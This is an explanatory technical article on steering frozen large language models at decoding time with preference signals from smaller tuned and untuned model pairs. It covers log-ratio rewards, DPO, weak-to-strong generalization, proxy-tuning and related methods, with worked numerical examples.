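# Steering Large Language Models with Preference Signals from Smaller Models

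## What it means for a small model to guide a larger one

Preference tuning turns a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant whose answers people like. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, which is expensive for the largest models. Steering with a smaller model leaves the large model's weights unchanged. A developer instead tunes a small model, measures how the tuning changed its word choices, and applies the same change to the large model's word choices as the large model writes.

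*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the problem asks how much she makes. Llama2-13B, an untuned model with 13 billion weights, answered only "$16". The researchers then adjusted its output word by word, using the difference between two 7-billion-weight models from the same family, one untuned and one tuned for conversation. With this adjustment, the 13B model subtracted the eggs Janet eats, then the eggs she bakes with, to get nine, and correctly answered $18. Liu and colleagues found that the words the adjustment promoted most were mainly words of reasoning and style.

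The target is the large model, which is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. The guide is the small model, or pair of small models, that supplies the signal.

### Tokens, logits and the tuned pair

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

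p(v) = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Suppose the target model is choosing between only two tokens and gives them logits of 2 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Now suppose that tuning raised the small model's logit for the second token by 2 and left the first unchanged. Adding that change to the target's logits gives 2 and 3, so the probabilities become 27% and 73%.

The change comes from comparing the same small model before and after tuning. The usual measure is the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a token or an answer under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. The subtraction matters because the tuned model's predictions combine what it gained from tuning with the gaps in its knowledge due to its small size. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7B model scored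 56.7% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. Its score fell to roughly 50% when it was trained to imitate a tuned 1.5B model that scored 51.3%, but rose to 63.1% when it was trained on the difference between the 1.5B model before and after tuning.

A steered target can also outperform both its guide and the target alone. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered a frozen 32B model with a pair of 1.5B models. On one polynomial problem, the guide alone answered 100, the target alone answered 55, and the steered target gave the correct answer, 15. That problem was hand-picked, but the steered target also had the highest average score on AIME 2024, with 22.5% against 16.2% for the guide and 14.6% for the target alone. The guide had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions rather than from preferences,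 though a variant also used preference tuning. A pair passes on whatever its tuning changed, so the effect on the target depends on what the developer tuned it on.

### Preferences, and how far to follow them

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a mark for the one that a judge preferred. To learn from them, developers usually assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that judges choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write it in the standard form:

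P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, so about a quarter of the labels should favour the lower-scoring answer. If its reward is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. A reward model is a network that learns r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tuned model and its untuned version can do the same job, since the log-ratio of their probabilities can serve as a reward.

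No learned reward is right everywhere, and a model that chases one without limit will find the answers it overrates. Developers therefore restrict how far tuning may move the model, and they measure the distance by KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π is the changed model and π_ref is the original. The value is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. In the two-token example above, the swap gives a value of 0.46. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) frame alignment as maximising expected reward while keeping this quantity below a fixed bound. They also point out that the model used to define the reward can differ from the reference model in the bound. A single pair can therefore steer many targets, because the small untuned model can be used to define the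 reward while each frozen target serves as the reference for its own bound.

### Two reasons to want it

The plainer reason to guide a large model with a small one is that tuning the large model directly is expensive. Reinforcement learning, the most demanding form of tuning, requires the model to generate many answers, collect scores for them and update. Feng and colleagues observe that a developer has to repeat this for every new large model. A pair of small models needs tuning only once. Direct tuning is also sometimes impossible because the large model's weights are private.

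Liu and colleagues report that their 7B pair closed 88% of the gap between an untuned 70B model and the version its developer had tuned directly. That figure is an average over five tests, and the results varied widely. On arithmetic problems, the steered 70B model got 32.0% right, against 9.6% untuned and 51.8% tuned directly, which closes a little over half the gap. On open-ended questions that invite false answers, it beat the directly tuned model, 85.1% to 79.6%, which raised the average. A later method, *LLMdoctor* (2026), used one 7B guide for targets of 7B, 13B and 70B. The guided 70B model's answers won 82.5% of comparisons with those of a fixed 7B reference model, against 82.0% for a 70B model with full preference tuning. The half-point difference is too small to show which is better, but the result is respectable for a target that had no preference training.

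Steering moves part of the bill from training to use. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up the extra models fitted on the same two graphics processors as the target, and full tuning would have needed an estimated eight larger ones. Their steered model wrote about 25% more slowly, though, and it pays that price on every answer. (They ran the three models one after another; running them in parallel would recover most of the speed.)

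The other reason concerns supervision. Preference tuning relies on a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no available judge, human or machine, may be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. People would then be weak supervisors of a stronger system. Researchers can study a version of that situation now by having a small model guide a large one and checking the results against known correct answers.

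### The experiment behind the weak-to-strong question

The question in its present form comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much of a strong model's ability a weak model's labels can bring out. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label fresh examples. These are the weak labels, mistakes included.
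2. Train a large model on the weak labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student no better than its supervisor scores zero.

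Burns and colleagues tested untuned models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three families of tasks. On 22 language classification datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but near zero with the smallest supervisors, and recovery fell as the student grew.

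The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. It is the most relevant task for anyone who wants to pass on preferences, and it had the worst results of the three. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. Additional training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, helped. Combining this with stopping when the student scored best against the correct labels raised the figure to 30–40%, but a real user would not have those labels. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), states that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

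Newer methods have surpassed these results. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict which weak labels were correct and discarded the rest. With a 0.6B teacher that got 52.6% of knowledge questions right, a 14B student reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels. On chat preferences, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Nine AI research agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' stronger ideas in Anthropic's production training,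 it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Le and colleagues also found that gains can fail to carry over between datasets. One of their 8B reward models beat its weak teacher by 0.33 points on the kind of preferences it had trained on but fell 2.61 points below the teacher on another set.

Burns and colleagues measure recovery from the weak teacher's score, while Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure it from the untrained student's, and the choice can completely change the conclusion. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' runs, the teacher scored 43.1%, the student scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels, and the ceiling was 81.2%. Recovery was 12% by their formula but 83% by that of Burns and colleagues, which counts ability the student already had before training. That ability accounts for nearly all of the 83%. Liu and colleagues' "gap closed" also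 starts from the untuned target, which is the sensible baseline for steering. Recovery figures should be reported with the raw scores, because a small gap between the teacher and the ceiling can also inflate them. In one of Le and colleagues' comparisons, a gain of 2.21 points came out as roughly 2,700% because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher.

### Training on weak labels and steering a frozen model

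Zhou and colleagues describe steering as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization. The label fits the aim of improving a stronger model with a weaker one, but it obscures a difference in mechanism.

Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels gives it a chance to avoid learning some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, the strong student tended not to learn mistakes that had no pattern it could easily pick up. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all of them had trained to reproduce those labels. But in reward modelling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, as it began to fit the errors too.

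A frozen target cannot learn to correct its guide's errors. If the pair wrongly favours a token in some context, it does so by the same amount each time that context recurs. Only the strength of the target's own preference protects it from the error. In the two-token example, a push of 2 overturned logits of 2 and 1. Had the logits been 6 and 1, the same push would have left the first token at 95%. A guide's errors therefore do most damage where the target was nearly undecided or already leaned the same wrong way. Zhou and colleagues instead let the guide choose among drafts the target has written, which avoids altering the logits, but the target still does not learn.

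Using a small model this way means answering six questions in order, because each answer limits the next.

1. Which signal? The log-ratio of a tuned and untuned pair is the usual choice, and it is only as good as the tuning behind it.
2. How should the signal reach the target: through the logits of each token, or through a choice among drafts?
3. How noisy is it? Labels that flip at random blur a preference. Labels that always favour the longer answer, say, replace it with a different one.
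4. Which of the guide's errors does the target share? On those items the target's own preference offers no protection.
5. How strong should the guidance be? A single number, the guidance strength λ, multiplies the log-ratio before it is added to the target's logits. Set too low it does nothing, and set too high it carries the target far from what it knows.
6. Would it be better to train the target on the signal instead? That takes access to the weights and a budget for training, and it is the only option under which the target can learn to disregard some of the guide's mistakes.

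## Reading a preference out of a small model

The reason for treating the log-ratio as a reward comes from the objective of preference tuning, which is high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the untuned model:

average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

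π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the untuned model gives 80% to an answer with reward 0 and 20% to an answer with reward 1, and β is 0.5. The factors are 1 and e² (about 7.4), so the products are 0.80 and 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.28, gives 35% and 65%.

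Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio. In the example, the two log-ratios are −0.82 and +1.18. Multiplying their difference, 2, by β recovers the true difference in reward, 1.

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to simplify tuning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with β times the log-ratio, then adjusts the language model until its log-ratios predict the judges' choices. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the comparison. DPO therefore avoids computing Z(x), which would require summing over every possible answer.

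### What the pair does not reveal

Someone who has only the two models can compute the log-ratio but not β, so they can't determine the scale of the reward, as Feng and colleagues point out. A log-ratio of +3.5 is equally consistent with a reward of 3.5 when β is 1 and a reward of 0.35 when β is 0.1. This matters for steering because the optimum depends on reward divided by β, and a guide with an unknown scale can't be used to determine how strongly to steer.

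The other missing quantity is β · log Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt but varies between prompts. Omitting it does less harm, because preferences depend only on differences in reward and steering only compares continuations of the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimal model. But without it, a log-ratio of +3 on one question and +1 on another doesn't show which question got the better answer.

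Zero is also not a neutral score, because the log-ratio averaged over the untuned model's own answers is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever tuning has changed the model's answer probabilities. Developers often train a model on the preferred answers before applying DPO, and the probability of those answers tends to fall during DPO. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative average to explain this drop. The tuning still works because the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens.

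### What the subtraction removes

Take two answers to the same prompt, with these log-probabilities under a small model:

| | Tuned | Untuned | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | −42.0 | −45.5 | +3.5 |
| Answer 2 | −38.0 | −39.0 | +1.0 |

The tuned model gives answer 2 about 55 times the probability of answer 1, down from about 665 times before tuning. Because tuning cut this ratio twelvefold, answer 1 has the higher log-ratio, even though the tuned model would write answer 2 far more often. Answer 2 may just be shorter or more conventionally worded, either of which tends to raise an answer's probability under both models. The strength of the preference implied by the 2.5 gap between the log-ratios depends on the missing β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would choose answer 1 in 92% of comparisons if β was 1, but in only 56% if β was 0.1.

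Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels anything that contributes equally to both, including gaps in knowledge. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two possible cities. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but cannot identify the correct city. Their log-ratio therefore favours places over years, and the large model supplies the correct city.

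Mitchell and colleagues' averages over three model families also show this cancellation. They measured how much a large tuned model improved on a small tuned one, and how much of that improvement a large untuned model achieved with a small pair's log-ratio. It achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy but only about 30% of the improvement in helpfulness. The log-ratio mostly cancelled the small models' ignorance, but it was still limited by what small-scale tuning had taught them.

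Subtracting the untuned model also leaves in any errors the small model learned during tuning, because the untuned model doesn't have them. For example, a bias towards long answers in the preference labels would remain, as would anything the model learned wrongly from good labels.

The subtraction also allows a small model to judge answers it could not write. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-weight model on pairs of routes through a graph. One route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the other was not. On new graphs, the valid route had the higher log-ratio 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a valid route itself. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to twenty in a billion, its log-ratio is 3. That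 can be enough to rank it first, even though the model will still almost never generate it. The task is artificial, but the result counters the objection that a guide must be able to write good answers itself.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log-ratio splits exactly into a sum:

log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = Σ_t log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

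Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Steering needs these separate terms because it acts before the answer is complete. But the judges only compared whole answers, so it isn't obvious that the score of a single token means anything.

*From r to Q* shows that if the tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, β times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in value it causes. Value is the expected future reward under the best continuation policy, minus that policy's KL penalty. When only finished answers earn a reward, each token before the last contributes only the change in value. For example, if the value is 1.0 at the start, 1.6 after the first sentence and 0.9 after the second, the sentences contribute +0.6 and −0.7, and their sum, −0.1, is the change since the start. Zhou and colleagues rely on this result when they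 use the partial sum to choose which unfinished answers to continue.

In practice, tuning doesn't reach the exact optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that every reward equals some model's log-ratio, up to the constant for each prompt, but a given small network may be unable to represent that model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses this case. DPO finds the closest reward that the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The result can reverse a preference, or even give the tuned model a lower average reward than the untuned one.

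One reply, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that every tuned model is the exact optimum for its own log-ratio. That is true by construction, so it can't show that the log-ratio matches what the judges wanted. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get something more useful out of it. For any pair, however badly tuned:

log-ratio of the unfinished answer = log of the average of exp(log-ratio of the finished answer)

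The average is over the ways the untuned model might finish, so the partial sum is always a forecast of the pair's own final score. We need to assume an exact optimum only to equate that score with the judges' reward.

The forecast is optimistic because the exponential gives good endings more weight. If half the endings would bring the final log-ratio to +2 and half to −2, the plain average is 0, but the formula gives 1.3. The forecast is also based on endings written by the small untuned model, whereas during steering the target writes the ending. A target that tends to finish differently can get a very different score.

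The partial scores are still useful in practice. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8B model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They then used the log-ratio to score each step of new solutions, and ranked 64 attempts at each problem by their lowest step score. This method beat their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many ways of completing it, and used less than a thirty-eighth of the training data. Adding step labels to their method did not improve it further.

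For ordinary preferences the evidence is thinner. *From r to Q* gives one hand-picked example, a summary of a Reddit post in which the researchers changed a salary of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management job. The token scores of a DPO-tuned 2.8B model changed at the two false details and barely anywhere else. The researchers also searched for the summaries that the tuned model rated most probable, which in theory amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, as one would expect if the learned reward were only roughly right.

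### Three alternatives to the log-ratio

A developer can also train a small model specifically to score answers. There are three main designs, and they differ in what they need.

| Signal | What training needs | Small models to run | Suits unfinished answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Preference pairs, or nothing if a tuned and untuned pair already exists | Two | Yes |
| Reward model for whole answers | Preference pairs | One | No |
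| Scorer for unfinished answers | A reward for finished answers, and access to a base model | One | Yes |
| Token-by-token reward model | Preference pairs | One | Yes |

A great advantage of the log-ratio is that it may need no training. Zhou and colleagues steered 70B models with pairs of 7B models that other developers had released. When a suitable pair is available, the log-ratio is the natural method to try first.

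**A reward model for whole answers** is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a finished answer into a single number. Razin and colleagues trained whole-answer and log-ratio reward models on the same data, starting from the same six models of 1B to 8B parameters. The log-ratio did worse when they paraphrased or translated the answers, but as well or better on mathematics and code. They trace the weakness to its dependence on particular tokens. Training that raises one answer's log-ratio may not raise that of a differently worded answer with the same meaning, and can even lower it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which covered models of 2B to 7B, also found that whole-answer reward models consistently did better. A whole-answer reward model is therefore the better choice for choosing among finished drafts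 in ordinary conversation, if the developer has the resources to train one.

A model trained only on complete answers is a poor choice for steering word by word. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested ARGS, a method that applies such a model to unfinished text. At its usual strength of 1.5, ARGS produced gibberish on a benchmark with longer answers, and they had to cut the strength to 0.4. Transfer-Q instead extends each candidate token by 20 more tokens and scores the result. It took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS.

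**Controlled Decoding** avoids both problems by training a scorer on unfinished answers. At any point in an answer, the scorer predicts the average reward the answer will earn if a frozen base model writes the rest. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained it in two ways:

- The base model writes complete answers, an existing reward function scores them, and the final score becomes the training target at every earlier point in the answer.
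- The developer starts from a stored set of answers. The target at each point is the scorer's own prediction one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. The actual reward enters only at the end.

Unlike the log-ratio, the scorer can learn from how the target finishes answers, if the developer has the resources to use the target as the base model. Mudgal and colleagues found that this may not be necessary, because a scorer trained with the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family also worked on two larger ones, where it performed about as well as choosing the best of many complete answers.

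The scorers, which predict the outcome early, are less accurate than the reward model that supplied their training scores. On pairs of finished answers, they picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the gap. Controlled Decoding makes most sense when the developer already has a reward that didn't come from preference pairs, such as a safety classifier or, in one of their experiments, the length of the answer.

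**GenARM** trains a small language model so that its own log-probabilities are the reward:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Training raises this sum for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The method uses no untuned model, so steering runs one small model per token instead of two. Xu and colleagues prove that the design can express any set of preferences a whole-answer reward model can, because subtracting the right constant for each prompt turns any reward into a valid log-probability without changing which answers are preferred. Training a 7B model this way takes only slightly longer than training a whole-answer reward model of the same size, at 12,162 seconds compared with 11,722.

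Scoring answers with only the tuned model from a DPO pair is unreliable, because DPO stores the preference in the difference between the tuned and untuned models. In the worked example, the tuned model alone ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues dropped the untuned model from their mathematics scorer with little or no loss of accuracy, but they had built that scorer from a model that had already gone through preference tuning.

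GPT-4 compared the outputs of the different methods on 300 prompts. A 7B model steered by GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%, and was roughly level with a 7B model tuned by DPO. On a 70B target, a 7B GenARM guide recovered more than 70% of the difference in win rate between the untuned model and its DPO-tuned version when the opponent was a 7B model, and 50–60% when the opponent was GPT-4. Xu and colleagues didn't include steering by a tuned and untuned pair in these comparisons, so their results don't show which of the two signals is better.

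*GenARM* argues that its method is more flexible than DPO, since DPO ties its result to the model it tunes. That is true when the DPO-tuned model is deployed directly, but the log-ratio between a tuned model and its untuned version can steer other models too. GenARM is the better choice when a developer has preference data but no existing pair of tuned and untuned models, and wants to steer token by token with the least computation during use. Developers can also use it to balance several preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by training a guide for each and weighting the guides during use. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate guides with one model that adjusts to the chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) builds on the same token-level reward.

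## Adding the small model's log-ratio to the large model's logits

The most direct way to apply a log-ratio is to add it to the target's logits each time the target is about to choose a token. The guidance strength λ sets how much of it to add:

p(next token) = softmax( s_target + λ · (s_tuned − s_untuned) )

Each s is one model's list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Using logits instead of log-probabilities doesn't change the result, because the two differ by the same constant for every token and softmax cancels it.

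Writing an answer takes five steps, repeated for each token:

1. Give all three models the prompt and everything written so far.
2. Read off each model's logits for the next token.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, subtract the untuned small model's logit from the tuned one's, multiply by λ and add the result to the target's logit.
4. Apply softmax and draw a token from the resulting probabilities, or take the most probable one.
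5. Append that token to the text that all three models read.

The models can receive the prompt in different formats. Liu and colleagues wrapped it in chat markers for the tuned small model, which had been trained on that format, and gave the other two models plain text.

### A three-token example

The formula is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (tuned ÷ untuned)^λ, where "tuned" and "untuned" are the probabilities that the tuned and untuned small models assign to that token, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

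| Token | Target | Untuned | Tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Result, λ = 1 | Result, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With λ = 1, the products are 0.300, 0.525 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum, 0.875, gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.60 and 0.06. With λ = 2, the ratios are squared to 0.25, 3.06 and 0.25, which raises B's probability to 0.84. B overtakes A when λ reaches about 0.55.

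Tuning halved the small model's probabilities for both A and C, so their log-ratios are equal. Adding these to the target's logits therefore leaves A six times as likely as C at every value of λ.

The rule is only an approximation for whole answers. The formula for the best tuned model, from the previous section, divides once, by a total over complete answers that is impractical to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead divide at every token, as in the example, which ignores how each token affects later totals. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the total at the second step is 0.875 after A, the same as the total in the example, but 1.5 after B. The whole-answer formula would then make B 1.7 times as likely relative to A as the token rule does. With λ = 1, every total would be exactly 1 if the target and the untuned small model gave the same probabilities. The error therefore comes from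 their disagreement, which is unavoidable when one is much larger than the other.

### Early versions, 2021 to 2024

The models in the early experiments are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The formula has hardly changed.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They trained one small model on about 1.4 million non-toxic web comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, then subtracted the toxic model's logits from the non-toxic model's, whereas later methods subtract an untuned model's. The target generated 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, at least one continuation was toxic for 52% of prompts. With λ = 2, this fell to 11.8% with the smallest pair and 12.8% with the largest, which was the same size as the target. The smallest pair reduced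 fluency more, however. It raised perplexity, which is higher when a reference model finds the text less predictable, from 25 to 38, compared with 32 for the largest pair.

Most of the benefit came from the subtraction, since the non-toxic model on its own still produced toxic text for 46% of prompts. The method needs only the target's output probabilities. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 Ada returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reweighting those cut the toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

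Mitchell and colleagues called their version emulated fine-tuning. Besides steering a large untuned model with a small pair, they steered a small untuned model with a large pair, to separate the effects of scale in pretraining and in tuning. They used λ = 1 and models from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 judged the answers. A score of 0 means the answers were no better than the small tuned model's, and 1 means they were as good as the large tuned model's.

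| Combination | Factual accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model, small pair | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Small untuned model, large pair | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Larger pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, and larger-scale tuning mainly improved helpfulness. However, the average factual accuracy score over all model families comes to 0.31 only if two negative Falcon results count as zero. The small untuned Falcon model combined with the large pair scored −2.39 and −1.53 on the two sets of prompts, much worse than the small tuned model. Even so, the small pair's low helpfulness score suggests that small pairs may pass on preferences poorly.

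The same formula is equivalent to the tuned small model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. Mitchell and colleagues tried amplifying that difference by 1.5, which strengthens the effect of pretraining scale without changing the effect of tuning. On a programming test, an untuned 70B model solved 20.7% of problems, the ordinary combination 22.0%, the amplified one 25.6% and the directly tuned 70B model 28.0%. The amplified combination therefore closes 67% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models. Mitchell and colleagues report 84% because they measure the gap from the tuned 7B model's 12.8%.

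Liu and colleagues named the method proxy-tuning in 2024 and tested it on standard benchmarks, again with λ = 1. Their 7B pair closed an average of 88% of the gap for Llama-2-70B, as described earlier, and 91% for the 13B model. They also tuned a 7B model on school arithmetic problems with worked solutions that put the final answer after four hash symbols. The steered targets used this format at least 99.7% of the time, although only the small model had trained on it. Steering can therefore make a target produce text it would almost never write on its own, but it transfers unwanted changes just as readily.

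That arithmetic pair raised the 70B target from 9.6% to 53.9%, while full tuning of the 70B model reached 67.9%. Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA, a lighter form of tuning that trains a small set of added weights. At 70B, LoRA scored higher than steering on arithmetic (63.0% vs. 53.9%) and trivia questions (75.3% vs. 62.7%), but took about 15 times as long to train as the 7B guide. At 13B, LoRA scored higher on trivia, but steering scored higher on arithmetic. LoRA is therefore worth trying before steering for a developer who has the large model's weights and enough compute to train it.

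A small model may improve a larger one whose weights are private, even if the small model is weaker at the task. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on recent news and used it to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about current events. The 7B model scored 37.2% alone, but steering with it raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%. The test favoured the 7B model because they had trained it on articles retrieved for the same questions.

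Liu and colleagues got weaker results on code. A 7B model specialised in Python solved 53.6% of problems from a set based on Stack Overflow questions. With that model as the guide, the 13B target solved 42.8% and the 70B target 50.6%, so the guide did better alone than either steered model. On a second programming test, the guide scored 68.9%, the steered 13B target 65.7% and the steered 70B target 70.7%. They suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised.

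### Frozen models on competition mathematics

In 2025, researchers began using the formula to transfer reasoning skills learned by small models. *RAST* (2025) uses a small model tuned by reinforcement learning. In one example, the guidance promotes "instead", which can introduce a new approach to a problem, but does not affect an ordinary "of".

Zhang and colleagues steered a frozen 32B target model with a 1.5B guide and report an average gain of 21.5% relative to the target's own score. They also adapted the guide to the target by training it on preference pairs that ranked the target's correct short answers above the guide's wrong long ones, and the guide's correct long answers above the target's wrong short ones. This trains the guide to correct the target's mistakes while preserving its correct answers. The relative gain rose to 24.2%, a small improvement given that a developer would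 have to retrain the guide for each target. They also note that applying the log-ratio at every token can make the output repetitive.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, report much larger gains. They trained a 1.7B model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it and its untuned version to steer two frozen targets from the same Qwen3 family. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

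| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| 4B target alone | 13.6% |
| 4B target, steered | 33.0% |
| 14B target alone | 25.9% |
| 14B target, steered | 41.1% |
| 14B model tuned by its developer | 43.3% |

The steered 14B model came within about two points of its developer's tuned version, although that version ran without its extended reasoning mode and wasn't tuned only for mathematics. Both targets were untuned models, which have a lot of room for improvement. The guide had also learned from whether its answers were correct, a much cleaner signal than people's preferences.

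Yang and colleagues trained separate 1.7B guides for code and for following instructions. The instruction guide shows why a guide can't be judged by its own test score alone. Between steps 200 and 400 of training, its score rose, but its median answer shrank from 152 words to 22, and the share of answers under five words grew from 8% to 40%. They used the version from step 200.

On code, plain steering failed much as it did in the 2024 experiments. The steered 4B target did worse than the tuned 1.7B model alone. The mathematics and code results differ partly because the formula has a flaw, which Yang and colleagues found a way to fix.

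### When both small models consider a token negligible

The formula depends on the ratio between the small models' probabilities, even when both are tiny. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is 1,000, although the tuned model would still almost never write the token.

If the target gives that token a probability of 0.1%, multiplying by 1,000 produces a weight of 1. Suppose the ratios for all the other tokens are close to 1, so their combined weight is about 0.999. The token's probability then jumps from 0.1% to about 50% because of a difference between two tiny numbers. Mitchell and colleagues warned that models may estimate such small probabilities poorly. A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, which gives many chances for one of these ratios to be badly wrong. These errors may do more harm in code than in ordinary prose because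 a single wrong token can stop a program from running.

Yang and colleagues add a support gate. A token counts as supported if at least one of the small models gives it a probability of 10⁻⁴ or more. The gate then changes the log-ratio as follows:

- If the token is supported, the log-ratio stays as it is.
- If the token is unsupported and its log-ratio is positive, the log-ratio becomes zero.
- If the token is unsupported and its log-ratio is negative, the log-ratio stays as it is.

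In the example, both small models fall below the threshold, so the token stays at about 0.1%. The gate has to use log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because the constant that softmax normally cancels could change which logit differences are positive.

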